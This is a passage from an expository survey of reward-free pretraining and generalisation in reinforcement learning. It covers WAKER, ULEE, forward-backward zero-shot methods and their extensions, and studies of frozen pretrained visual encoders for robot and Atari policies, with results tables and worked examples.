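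The WAKER algorithm estimates the error in each environment from the disagreement among several predictors, as in Plan2Explore. It picks a random environment 20% of the time and otherwise favours those with high estimated error. The baseline picks environments uniformly at random. Both methods explore with Plan2Explore and train task policies inside the finished world model.

| Test | Uniform choice | WAKER |
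|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, worst 10 of 100 environments | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Walker crossing terrain, worst 10 of 100 environments | 749 | 818 |
| One more block than in training | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Walker, steeper terrain than in training | 603 | 660 |
| Hopper, steeper terrain than in training | 260 | 322 |
| Hopper, stairs | 404 | 398 |

The last four rows are averages over several tasks in conditions the agent never met in training. WAKER helps with an additional block and with a steeper slope, both of which extend something that already varied in training. It brings no gain for the hopper on stairs, which are a different kind of terrain. A variant of WAKER that favours environments where the error is falling fastest scored 417 on the stairs, but that difference is small given five training runs per method.

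The agent needed both varied environments and curiosity-driven exploration. When it explored only the most complex block arena, it scored 0.24 in the worst sorting environments, well below its score when environments were chosen uniformly. When it explored with random actions, its worst-case sorting score was about 0.01, even with WAKER choosing the environments. A mixture that the researchers weighted by hand towards complex environments roughly matched WAKER on terrain but scored only 0.48 at sorting. This suggests that even people who know the environments well can misjudge which ones an agent needs to practise in.

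### Learning to adapt

Training cannot cover every situation, so an agent may do better to learn how to cope with unfamiliar ones. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* describes ULEE, a method that trains a policy over "lifetimes" of several episodes in the same environment. The policy adapts by using its memory of earlier observations, actions and rewards, while its weights stay fixed. The policy isn't told the goal, so it has to infer it from the rewards. In this it resembles the agent with memory in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game.

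During pretraining, the rewards come from goals that ULEE generates itself. ULEE measures a goal's difficulty by how often the policy fails in the last episodes of a lifetime, after it has had time to adapt. If the policy fails 20 times while it searches and then succeeds in 7 of the last 10 episodes, the difficulty is 0.3. A second policy learns to reach states that would make difficult goals, and a third network predicts how difficult those goals are. ULEE trains on goals whose difficulty is between 0.1 and 0.9. Measuring difficulty by first attempts worked less well, especially in the harder tests.

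The tests used small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby squares and has to discover the rules by which objects interact. The combinations of goals, rules and objects were held out from pretraining. Within 20 episodes, the ULEE policy reached more than twice as many goals as a policy pretrained with DIAYN, and over 30 episodes its average return rose up to threefold. But in two of the three benchmarks, it received no reward on 60% of the tasks.

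A further test changed the layout of the world. The table shows average returns after 20 episodes of adaptation for two types of pretraining goal. In one, the agent has to produce a certain number of each kind of object. In the other, it has to reproduce an exact arrangement of the grid, including its own position.

| New task | Random actions | DIAYN, object counts | ULEE, object counts | DIAYN, exact grid | ULEE, exact grid |
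|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Find a key and open a door, large grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

ULEE transfers well to unlocking doors when its goals are based on object counts. When they are based on exact arrangements, it does no better at unlocking doors than random actions, but it appears to do better at crossing an empty room, where only position matters. The scores for the empty room vary a lot across the four training runs. DIAYN shows the same pattern in the empty room. ULEE invents its own goals, but a person decides what kind of goals it can invent, and that decision supplies much of the abstraction that transfers. Object counts alone were not enough, since DIAYN also used them and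 could not unlock the door.

### Coverage, adaptation and performance under shift

Researchers evaluate reward-free agents using three measurements that are easy to confuse. State coverage is how much of an environment an agent visits. Speed of adaptation is how much practice it needs on a new task. Performance under shift is how well it performs in a changed environment without any practice there. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another.

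Coverage is itself ambiguous, as Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*. An agent may discover many states over the course of pretraining and still end up with a policy that stays in a small region. Curiosity encourages this, because a familiar place stops being rewarding and the policy can forget how to get back to it. They instead measure where the final policy spends its time. If d(x) is the share of time in state x, with earlier steps counting for more, they minimise

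Σ d(x)².

A policy that divides its time equally among four rooms scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one that spends 97% of its time in the first room and 1% in each of the others scores 0.94. A list of the rooms the agent entered during training could be the same for both.

The kind of coverage that matters depends on what carries over to the new task. Plan2Explore keeps its recorded data and trains a new policy from them, so a room it visited only once can still be useful. This works only if someone can label the old data with the new reward. If the reward appears only when the agent reaches a goal, the agent has to get there with its existing policy.

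Neither kind of coverage shows whether a skill would work from a different starting point. GenDa without its bottleneck covered slightly more floor than the full version on the original background, but did far worse when the background changed. Longer pretraining did not clearly help with different starting points. When GenDa's pretraining increased from 2 million to 10 million steps, the humanoid's success rose from 0.73 to 0.83 with a fixed start and fell from 0.77 to 0.68 with random starts, but both changes are within the variation between runs. The longer pretraining did help in a difficult maze, where success rose from 0.14 to 0.41.

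Fast adaptation can also hide brittleness. A policy that fails its first ten attempts in a new building and then recovers may score well after 20 episodes, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that could break something on the first attempt. Better initial performance can also come with worse adaptation. Keller and colleagues varied how long a task policy trained inside the pretrained world model before acting in the real environment. On the walker, more of this training improved both the initial score and the score after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the initial score but lowered the score after practice, and 500,000 updates made adaptation much worse with no further initial gain. The researchers' explanation is that the world model was accurate about familiar situations but not about those needed for further progress, so the policy became fixed on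 behavior it had already learned.

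## Policies prepared in advance for any reward

Plan2Explore's agent explores without a task reward, but once it receives one, it still has to train a new policy inside its world model. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to finish all training before the reward is known. A network learns from recorded states, actions and next states, without rewards. Once given a reward function, the agent has to act well without further training or planning. Researchers call such networks behavioural foundation models.

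### Predicting where a policy will go

These methods separate what an agent's behaviour leads to from how much anyone values the outcome. The first part is the successor measure. If an agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, its successor measure for a set of states X is

M^π(s, a, X) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t P(s_{t+1} ∈ X | s, a, π).

This is the expected number of later steps that the agent spends in X, with the discount γ making more distant steps count for less. The value of the action under any reward r is then

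Q(s, a) = Σ r(s′) M^π(s, a, s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and a policy reaches state x on its first step and state y on its third, where the episode ends. The successor measure is 1 for x and 0.9² = 0.81 for y. The same two numbers give the action's value under this policy for different rewards. If x earns 2 points and y loses 1, the action is worth 2 − 0.81 = 1.19. If only y earns a point, the action is worth 0.81.

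A table of these numbers for every state, action and policy would be enormous. The forward-backward method (FB), which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, compresses it into a product of two learned lists of numbers:

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′).

The forward network F describes where the agent is heading, the backward network B describes the state it might reach, and ρ(s′) is how often that state occurs in the records. The dot means multiplying the lists output by F and B entry by entry and adding the results. A third list, z, selects a policy, much like the extra input of a skill policy. In each state, the policy π_z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)·z.

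Unlike most skill policies, FB has a formula for turning a reward into the right z. Putting the product into the equation for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z, where z = the average of r(s)B(s) over the recorded states.

For example, suppose two states, x and y, appear equally often in the records, with B(x) = (2, 0) and B(y) = (0, 2). A reward of 1 for y and 0 for x gives z = (0, 1). If F is (0.8, 0.1) for going left and (0.2, 0.7) for going right, the two actions score 0.1 and 0.7, so the agent goes right. In practice, researchers often compute z from about 10,000 recorded states labelled with the new reward.

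During pretraining there is no reward, so the training program draws z at random. It trains F and B so that their prediction of the states the agent will visit from the current state matches the next state plus their discounted prediction from that next state. The next state comes from the recorded data, but the action taken there is the one π_z would choose, even if the data doesn't contain it.

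### A new reward in a familiar world

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the product reproduces the successor measure exactly, the policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features in B. But this guarantee applies to a single environment. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent trained "for a fixed MDP".

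A new reward changes r(s′) in the sum for Q but does not change the successor measure. If someone moves a wall or makes the robot heavier, the same actions lead to different states, so the successor measure changes too. A better z cannot correct for this if F still describes the environment before the change. Of the six kinds of shift for the cube robot, the method therefore addresses a new goal, but not a slippery table or a bottle in the way.

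Training on many environments does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose a goal is three steps away, behind the left door in half of the training layouts and behind the right door in the other half. The agent sees its own coordinates but not the layout. The correct door is worth 0.81 and the wrong one nothing, so each door averages

0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.405,

and the agent has no basis for choosing. If the goal were behind the left door in 60% of layouts, the averages would be 0.486 and 0.324, and the agent would always go left. More records from the same mixture would not help.

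The agent does just as badly in the training layouts, so its generalisation gap is zero and the failure is not overfitting. The hidden layout turns the task into a POMDP, as in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game. An agent with memory could try one door and then the other, but a standard FB policy depends only on the current state and z.

### Inferring the current environment

In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in small grid worlds with hidden doors. When they trained FB on one layout, most randomly drawn values of z led to the same action in a given state. When they trained it on a mixture of layouts, different values of z led to different actions. They also proved an upper bound on regret with two error terms. The first is the error that remains even with the best possible F and B, and it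 can only stay the same or grow as they add environments. The second comes from limited data and training, and may shrink. The bound is therefore consistent with more environments making the agent worse, but does not prove that they do.

Their remedy, Belief-FB, adds an encoder that reads a short record of movements in the current environment and describes the environment's dynamics as a list of numbers, h. The encoder trains by helping to predict next states, without rewards or labels for the environments. F receives h as an additional input. The researchers also tried giving h to B, but this worsened the results.

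In a second version, Rotation-FB, the training program draws z near the direction of h rather than uniformly from all directions. Policies for different environments then occupy different regions of the space, which reduces interference between them.

The table shows average scores in environments seen and not seen during training. The first two tests measure success at reaching goals in randomly generated rooms and mazes. In the third, a four-legged robot walks in wind from different directions. The fourth varies friction and tests the agents at lower levels than any in training.

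| Method | Rooms, seen / unseen | Maze, seen / unseen | Wind, seen / unseen | Friction, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.03 | −190 / 250 | Not reported |
| FB | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| FB with environment label | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
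| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

Standard FB does badly even in environments it trained on. It scores slightly higher than random actions in the rooms and mazes, although Bobrin and colleagues write that it fails to beat them in either. Its maze scores also vary a great deal. In unseen wind, it does only as well as random actions.

The version with environment labels receives a code for each training environment, so it doesn't have to average over them, and it gets the highest scores in seen environments. Its scores drop sharply in unseen ones, because a code such as "layout 12" contains no information about how a new layout differs from the others. Rotation-FB scores somewhat lower in seen environments but keeps between 63% and 86% of that performance in unseen ones.

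In the wind test, the training directions cover three quarters of a circle and the test directions come from the remaining quarter. When the researchers plotted h in two dimensions, the points lay almost exactly on a circle in order of wind direction, including the unseen directions. This suggests that the encoder learned an unlabelled abstract variable by predicting next states. The policy probably uses the wind direction, since F receives h and the policy does much better with h, but the researchers did not test this by altering h.

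Belief-FB and Rotation-FB are zero-shot only in that their weights stay fixed. Before acting on a task, they need a record of random movement in the new environment, and records shorter than a full episode of 100 steps worked poorly. In a large building, random movement might never reach a door that the task requires. Adding training layouts helped up to about 25, after which the gain was under 3%. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of change in dynamics.

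### Poor data and noisy observations

FB can also fail when the environment stays the same, if its training data is limited or repetitive. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that as the quantity and quality of the data fell, FB predicted higher values but its policies received little reward. In one demonstration, he removed every leftward action from a maze dataset and asked for policies to reach two goals. After a million training steps, FB could reach neither. A version that lowered its estimates for actions missing from the data reached both, so the remaining data contained enough information.

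The cause is the training step where π_z chooses an action that may not be in the records. This problem is common in offline reinforcement learning, but FB has to avoid overestimates for every z instead of for a single reward.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, looked for these errors in the learned successor measures. A successor measure counts visits, so it cannot be negative. But FB produced many negative values, and others that were far too large, on two tasks with a simulated walking robot. Pessimism about unrecorded actions, as Jeen used, moved the values closer to a plausible range but left large errors.

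The researchers' method, BREEZE, estimates the value of the best action from recorded actions only and keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise and can represent several good but different actions in the same situation. BREEZE also uses a more expressive design for F and B. Enlarging FB's original networks without changing their design brought no gain. The researchers report that BREEZE achieved the best or nearly the best results on two benchmarks. However, staying close to recorded behaviour limits how far the policy can improve on it.

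Noisy observations cause two other errors, which Jeen separated by adding noise to the input of different parts of FB. Noise in the input to B distorts z, so the agent pursues the wrong task. Noise in the input to F and the policy makes the agent misjudge its current state. He gave the networks a memory that summarises recent observations and actions, a remedy similar to the one for hidden layouts.

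Jeen also tried to repair weak models with more training. He pretrained models on 100,000 poor-quality records, then trained them on a larger and more varied set. After 250,000 training steps, they were no better than models trained on the larger set from scratch.

### Whether one representation can serve every reward

The methods so far assume that suitable F and B exist and that training can find them. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) question both assumptions in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*. They prove that in an environment with finitely many states and actions, an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. A 10 by 10 grid with four possible moves would need at least 400 dimensions. With continuous positions or movements, the number is infinite.

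Practical systems use far fewer dimensions, often 50 to 150. For any such compressed representation, some rewards make the error in the estimated optimal value arbitrarily large. A larger network does not remove this error if its output lists stay the same length. But the result does not show how common such rewards are among tasks people care about.

It is also unclear whether FB's training converges to a good solution. F is trained to predict the successor measure of a policy that F itself determines, so the usual proof that repeated updates converge fails. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach say that FB might still converge. But when they trained it for 100,000 steps in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers, errors remained. For instance, adding a constant to every reward should not change which action is best, but FB's representations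 did not fully satisfy this.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the fixed policy that produced the records. It then prepares policies that choose the best next action for each z, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards. This removes the circularity, and in the small environment its errors fell below one in a million. But the two methods have different targets, so the comparison shows only that one-step FB reaches its own target more reliably. Its policies may be worse than optimal if the task requires several successive improvements on the recorded behaviour.

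The researchers compared the methods in ten domains, each with four or five tasks. The table shows average scores in seven of them.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant in a maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube, numerical state | 2 | 3 | 30 |
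| Moving a cube, images | 12 | 14 | 13 |

One-step FB beats FB in eight of the ten domains and by a factor of about 1.4 on average, although much of that average gain comes from the quadruped. (The paper's abstract gives the average gain as 24%, which does not match its results.) One-step FB is still very weak at moving a cube when it receives numerical states, and a method that learns distances between states scores ten times as much on that task. The researchers suspect that one-step FB has difficulty with a reward given only at the goal because it provides so little information for choosing z.

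Some objectives, such as dividing time equally among several rooms, are not a sum of rewards, and the best policy for them may have to act randomly. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that FB may produce only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and proposes a softened version of FB to address this limitation.

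### What a short list of features leaves out

Compressing a reward into a short list of numbers, z, loses information even if training goes perfectly. Suppose B outputs the same numbers for two states that occur equally often. A reward of +1 in one and −1 in the other averages to z = 0, so every action scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer the good state. With a z of any finite length, some different rewards must share the same policy (Ollivier, 2025, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*), and the designer can only influence which ones.

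The best choice of features depends on which tasks are likely. The usual approach replaces a reward with its closest match among weighted sums of the features. Ollivier proves that this is optimal on average if rewards are like white noise, with the reward in each state independent of the others. The proof does not carry over in general to tasks with a single goal. He proposes choosing the features to maximise expected performance over a mixture of assumed task types, including noisy rewards, smooth rewards and scattered goals. This makes the designer's assumptions explicit, but the designer still has to choose the mixture.

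Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, examined the losses using features ordered by smoothness. The first features vary slowly across an environment, and later ones distinguish neighbouring states more sharply. In a grid with four rooms, they approximated a reward with five features. The approximation was too blurred, and the policy optimal for it never reached the goal.

They prove that the optimal value under the approximate reward differs from the true optimal value by at most

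(roughness of the reward) / ((1 − γ)√λ).

The roughness measures how much the reward changes between neighbouring states. λ grows with the number of features but never exceeds 2. If the reward is 1 in a single state that the agent cannot stay in, and 0 elsewhere, the roughness is 1. The bound is then at least 70 for γ = 0.99, although no policy can achieve a return above about 50. The theorem is more useful for rewards that vary gradually.

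Adding features does not reliably help in practice. On three simulated robots, the gains levelled off between 20 and 50 features, and the quadruped did best with a single feature that captured its torso height. Agents trained from scratch on a single task still did considerably better than the zero-shot policies.

To fix this, Chandrasekar and Machado train a second policy that selects a new behaviour every five steps. No single behaviour has to solve the whole task, so the agent can head for one room and then turn towards another. But the second policy trains for 200,000 steps on each new task, so the method is no longer zero-shot. The table shows averages over four tasks per robot. The last two columns compare the total reward earned during those 200,000 steps with that of an agent learning from scratch.

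| Robot | Change from zero-shot score, 10 features | Change from zero-shot score, 50 features | Reward relative to scratch, 10 features | Reward relative to scratch, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | +15% | 0% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Quadruped | +3% | +26% | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
| Walker | +447% | +72% | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |

The prepared behaviours clearly speed up learning in the environment they came from. The improvement over zero-shot scores is less consistent, and the largest percentage gains partly reflect very low starting scores. With 50 features, the cheetah became 20% worse at walking backward after the extra training. In principle, the second policy could keep choosing the original zero-shot behaviour and do no worse. Chandrasekar and Machado attribute the shortfall mainly to the fixed five-step interval, which can interrupt a behaviour at the wrong moment.

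## Policies trained on frozen pretrained encoders

Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to prepare a whole policy before the reward is known. Another approach pretrains only the encoder, then trains the policy with rewards or demonstrations. If the encoder stays frozen while the policy trains, the policy can learn only from the information in the encoder's output. Researchers can then test how the encoder affects the policy's robustness by swapping in another one and keeping everything else the same.

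In the usual experiment, researchers freeze a set of pretrained encoders, train policies on top of each one in a single environment, then change the environment and test the policies without further training. They then look for a property of the encoders that predicts which policies still perform well. Such a property would save a great deal of computing time, because training a policy takes far more computation than measuring an encoder. It would also be evidence about what a representation needs to contain for a policy to transfer.

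### A robot finger and eight cube colours

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, ran this experiment on a very large scale. Their robot is a single finger with three joints, which touches or pushes a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. They pretrained 240 encoders on simulated images of the arena. Each came from a variational autoencoder, which had to reconstruct the image from a code of 10 numbers. Training minimises

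reconstruction error + β × (distance between the codes' distribution and independent bell curves).

A larger β favours codes that keep the underlying factors separate. Half of the encoders were trained only on the β-weighted objective, with β set to 1, 2 or 4. The other half also received weak supervision to encourage disentanglement, so they were not strictly unsupervised.

The policies learned by reinforcement learning, with the encoder's 10 numbers and the finger's joint angles and velocities as input. The encoder therefore had to supply only the information about the cube. In the reaching task, the finger has to touch a cube that cannot move, and the reward at each step is

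750 × (previous distance to the cube − current distance).

The pushing task is to move the cube to a given place. The researchers trained 20 reaching policies for each of the 240 encoders and 10 pushing policies for each of 96 encoders, or 5,760 policies in all. They then trained another 5,760 with a regulariser that penalises large weights in the policy's first layer, bringing the total to 11,520.

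The pretraining images showed cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained with only four of those colours. This let the researchers separate two kinds of shift that most experiments mix together.

| Cube colour in the test | Encoder has seen it | Policy has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four training colours | Yes | Yes |
| One of the other four pretraining colours | Yes | No |
| A colour outside the eight | No | No |

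Nearly all the reaching policies had almost perfect training scores, while the pushing policies varied more. Policies with a higher training reward tended to do better on colours that the encoder had seen but the policy had not. Training reward did not predict success on colours that were new to both.

A plausible reason is that an encoder handles colours from its pretraining correctly, even if they never appeared in the policy's training. Its encoding of the cube's position is then similar to those from policy training, so a well-trained policy can use it. With a colour that is unfamiliar to the encoder, the encoded position may be wrong. Policy training doesn't measure how likely this error is, so two policies with equal training rewards can differ greatly in robustness.

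### A cheap test of the encoder

Träuble and colleagues used a proxy that was easier to measure to predict robustness. They took images for which they knew the cube's position and rotation and the angles of the joints. For each of these factors, they trained a small network to predict it from the encoder's 10 numbers, using images with some cube colours, and then measured its error on images with other colours. Smaller errors gave the encoder a higher score. They left colour out of the score because it was the factor they had changed.

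The proxy thus tests prediction under the same shift that the policy will face. Suppose that with one encoder the small network locates the cube to within 1 cm on familiar colours and 1.5 cm on new ones, and that with another it locates the cube to within 0.5 cm on familiar colours and 6 cm on new ones. A test on familiar colours alone would favour the second encoder, although a finger relying on it would often miss a cube of a new colour.

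The researchers compared measurements by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measurements put the encoders in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the reaching task with colours new to the encoder, the proxy score's correlation with the reward was about 0.8 without the regulariser and 0.9 with it. Prediction accuracy on familiar colours and reconstruction error had correlations with the reward that were close to zero or slightly negative. Most of the proxy's predictive power came from the cube's position and rotation, which the policy could not get from its other inputs. Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as training the small networks.

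The proxy was less useful for colours that were new only to the policy. When the policies were trained with the regulariser, it added nothing to what prediction accuracy on familiar colours already predicted. It also requires labelled images from the changed conditions, so someone has to foresee roughly what will change, as with the coin in CoinRun. The images need not match those conditions exactly, since scores from real camera images also predicted which policies would cope with new colours in simulation.

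The study also tested whether disentanglement helps. Identifying the underlying factors from unlabelled images requires further assumptions, but some of these encoders separated them almost perfectly. Disentangled encoders did slightly better on colours that they had seen but the policy had not. However, they also tended to be more informative, meaning that small networks could predict the factors from their outputs more accurately on familiar colours.

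To separate disentanglement from informativeness, Träuble and colleagues estimated each encoder's policy score from the scores of the five encoders closest to it in informativeness, then subtracted that estimate from the actual score. For example, if an encoder's policies scored 0.90 and those of its five neighbours averaged 0.88, informativeness would not account for the remaining 0.02. These remainders were unrelated to disentanglement. For colours new to the encoder, disentanglement did not correlate significantly with policy scores even before the adjustment.

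This is evidence against one version of Bengio's hope for pretraining, though the experiments used one robot and one family of encoders, and mostly tested changes of colour. An ordinary policy network has no built-in tendency to exploit separate factors. The researchers tried to create that tendency with the regulariser, but it made policies more robust in general without making them more dependent on disentanglement. Adding noise to the encoder's training images also improved robustness to colours the encoder had not seen.

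### A sphere and a real finger

A harder test replaced the cube with a sphere, though the object's shape had never varied in pretraining or policy training. With the four training colours, all 960 reaching policies tested came within 5 cm of the sphere on average. More than 98.5% did so with colours new only to the policy, and almost 70% with colours new to the encoder as well.

The sphere was a mild test of the policy, though Träuble and colleagues found the result surprising. The sphere was fixed in place, so the finger could make the same movement as for a cube in that position. The result shows that many encoders could locate an unfamiliar shape. The experiment did not include a sphere that rolled away when pushed, which would have changed the dynamics.

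They then ran 960 reaching policies on a real finger, without any training on the real robot. They had not used the proxy to choose these policies. Many reached a red cube at two positions. The proxy scores again predicted which policies would do best, and success with new colours in simulation was also a good predictor.

For the later trials on the real robot, the researchers picked 50 policies with high proxy scores on real images and tested them with a green and a blue cube at four positions each. About 80% placed the finger within 5 cm of the cube. That figure shows how well the proxy can work as a filter, but an unselected policy would probably do worse. For pushing, they again chose high-scoring policies, along with encoders trained on noisy images. They show several successful episodes but give no success rate.

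### Encoders made for robots

Robot laboratories often download a pretrained encoder instead of training their own. Some researchers have built encoders for robots by pretraining them on first-person videos of people handling objects. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these encoders make policies more robust than encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs do.

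They compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave, hammering a nail and putting a ring on a peg. For each encoder, they kept the encoder frozen and trained 60 small policies by behaviour cloning, with ten demonstrations per policy. They then changed the lighting or the textures, or added one, three or nine distracting objects. These are all changes in appearance, so the correct movements stayed mostly the same.

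Four of the encoders were made for manipulation or control. Two of them, R3M and VIP, clearly beat the standard encoders in the training environment, but under the visual changes the best of the four ranked only seventh out of 15. With one version of MVP, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images of people's hands and objects, the average success rate fell from 40% to 7%.

DINO, an encoder trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million ordinary photographs, did better than R3M, VIP and the larger version of MVP. It learned to give matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. R3M's pretraining videos had about four times as many frames as ImageNet has photographs, and looked much more like a robot's view. The cropping and recolouring may explain part of DINO's robustness, because they train an encoder to ignore the sort of changes the test made. Burns and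 colleagues conclude that the choice of such alterations mattered more than whether the training used labels.

Encoders trained to classify labeled ImageNet photographs were also among the more robust, and one of them beat both R3M and MVP. So the study is good evidence that a pretrained encoder can generalize to new visual conditions, but not that unsupervised pretraining does this better than supervised pretraining.

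### Segmentation as a predictor

Ten of the 15 encoders were vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the result. In some of these networks, the patches with high weights trace the outline of an object, even though nobody trained the networks to do so.

Burns and colleagues scored this ability with the Jaccard index. If A is the area that the attention weights pick out and B is the area of the object according to a human label, the index is

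J = (area in both A and B) / (area in A or B or both).

Suppose an object covers 100 small squares of an image and the attention covers 120, of which 80 lie on the object. Together they cover 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 squares, so the index is 80/140 ≈ 0.57. It would be 1 if the attention covered exactly the object's squares. Attention spread over all 1,000 squares of the image would score 0.1, even though it would include the whole object.

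The researchers calculated the index on a standard set of labelled photographs, which included no pictures of the robot tasks. Among the vision transformers, the index predicted success under the visual changes better than the alternatives did. The transformers with the highest index also kept the highest success rates as the number of distracting objects grew. A likely explanation is that encoders that separate objects from their surroundings pass less information about the surroundings to the policy. However, the study shows only a correlation, because nobody altered the attention weights to see whether the policies changed as a result.

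Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs, a common measure of encoder quality, was a poor predictor among the vision transformers. Shape bias, the tendency to classify objects by shape rather than texture, was also a poor predictor among them. It looked promising among the ResNets, an older type of convolutional network, but measurements were available for only three. The Jaccard index in this form does not apply to ResNets because they have no attention weights.

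Burns and colleagues also compared two encoders on a real robot picking up a screwdriver. They initialized the robot's visual network with each encoder's weights, trained the policy on 50 demonstrations, then moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light. The policy that started from MoCo-v3, an ImageNet encoder with a high index, succeeded in 4 of 10 trials. The one that started from MVP never succeeded. This result agrees with the simulations but is weak evidence by itself, because if the two encoders were equally good, all four successes would still come from the same encoder about 9% of the time.

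### From familiar games to different ones

The encoders in that comparison differed in data, size and design as well as in pretraining objective. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) held most of these factors constant. Its benchmark, Atari-PB, pretrains one type of network on the same 10 million recorded steps from 50 Atari games and varies only the objective.

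Some pretraining objectives use only images or video, others also use the recorded actions, and a third group uses the rewards as well. The researchers call features learned from images and video "task-agnostic" and the others "task-specific". They froze the main part of each encoder and trained new upper layers separately for each game, either by imitating 50,000 frames of expert play or by reinforcement learning over 50,000 steps. They did this for the 50 pretraining games, 10 new games of similar kinds, and 5 that work quite differently, such as one about stacking coloured tiles.

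| Pretraining data | Typical objective | Same 50 games | 10 similar games | 5 different games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | Fill in hidden parts | Better than frozen random weights | Better than frozen random weights | Better than frozen random weights |
| Video | Match a frame with a later one | Better than images | Better than images | Best overall |
| Video and actions | Predict the player's action | Better than video alone | Best overall | Worse than video alone |
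| Video, actions and rewards | Estimate the value of an action | Best overall | Behind video alone | Behind video alone |

The information that helped most in familiar games was the least useful in different ones. A network that predicts actions in *Space Invaders* learns to pick out the player's ship. Kim and colleagues found that it also picked out the player in a similar shooting game, but not in a game about trapping an opponent with a trail. Information about objects and motion is useful in almost any game, while knowledge of what earns points can mislead a policy when the goal changes. The simulated cheetah that had practised running forward had a similar problem running backward.

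The frozen video encoders did slightly better than networks trained from scratch on each game. But all the networks had training data from the new game, so the study measures adaptation and does not show that any policy would keep working if the game changed without warning. The study also had only five games in its most distant group.

Pretraining on recordings of more skilled play improved results on the pretraining games but did not reliably help on other games, probably because expert play is repetitive and covers fewer situations. Encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of an image did worse in games with tiny objects. This fits the concern, based on Deng and colleagues' theory, that an encoder can reconstruct most of an image without keeping the small object a policy needs.

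### New combinations on a real robot

Frozen encoders had much less success in a real kitchen. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to put a fork into a container. In the demonstrations, they changed one thing at a time, such as the type of fork, its position, the surface of the table or its height. They then tested pairs of changes that the robot had seen only separately, such as a changed fork position and a changed table height.

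The table gives the number of successes for policies that used a frozen encoder, either R3M or VC-1, and for two alternatives that trained the whole network. One alternative learned from scratch, and the other also used a large collection of earlier robot demonstrations.

| New combination | Frozen R3M | Frozen VC-1 | From scratch | With earlier robot data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of fork and table surface | 1/9 | 0/9 | 4/9 | 8/9 |
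| Position of fork and table surface | 0/9 | 0/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Position of fork and table height | 1/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 2/9 |
| Total | 2/27 | 0/27 | 5/27 | 15/27 |

The frozen encoders did no better than training from scratch, and possibly worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that such encoders are not effective for new combinations on real robots. But they observed that the robot moved more jerkily with frozen encoders, and the policy using VC-1 never completed the task in these tests. A policy that has trouble grasping a fork will fail on new combinations even if it can combine what it has learned, so the results may reflect poor control as much as poor generalisation.

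Differences between the experiments make the contrast with the Atari results less puzzling. The Atari encoders were pretrained on 50 games from the same console, and researchers then trained each policy on the game where they tested it. R3M was pretrained mostly on videos of people, with different hands and a different camera, and the robot had to act in each new combination with no further training. A robot also has to place its gripper precisely, whereas an Atari player only picks one of a few buttons. An encoder that distinguishes forks from bowls may still omit the differences of a few millimetres in position that decide whether a grasp succeeds.

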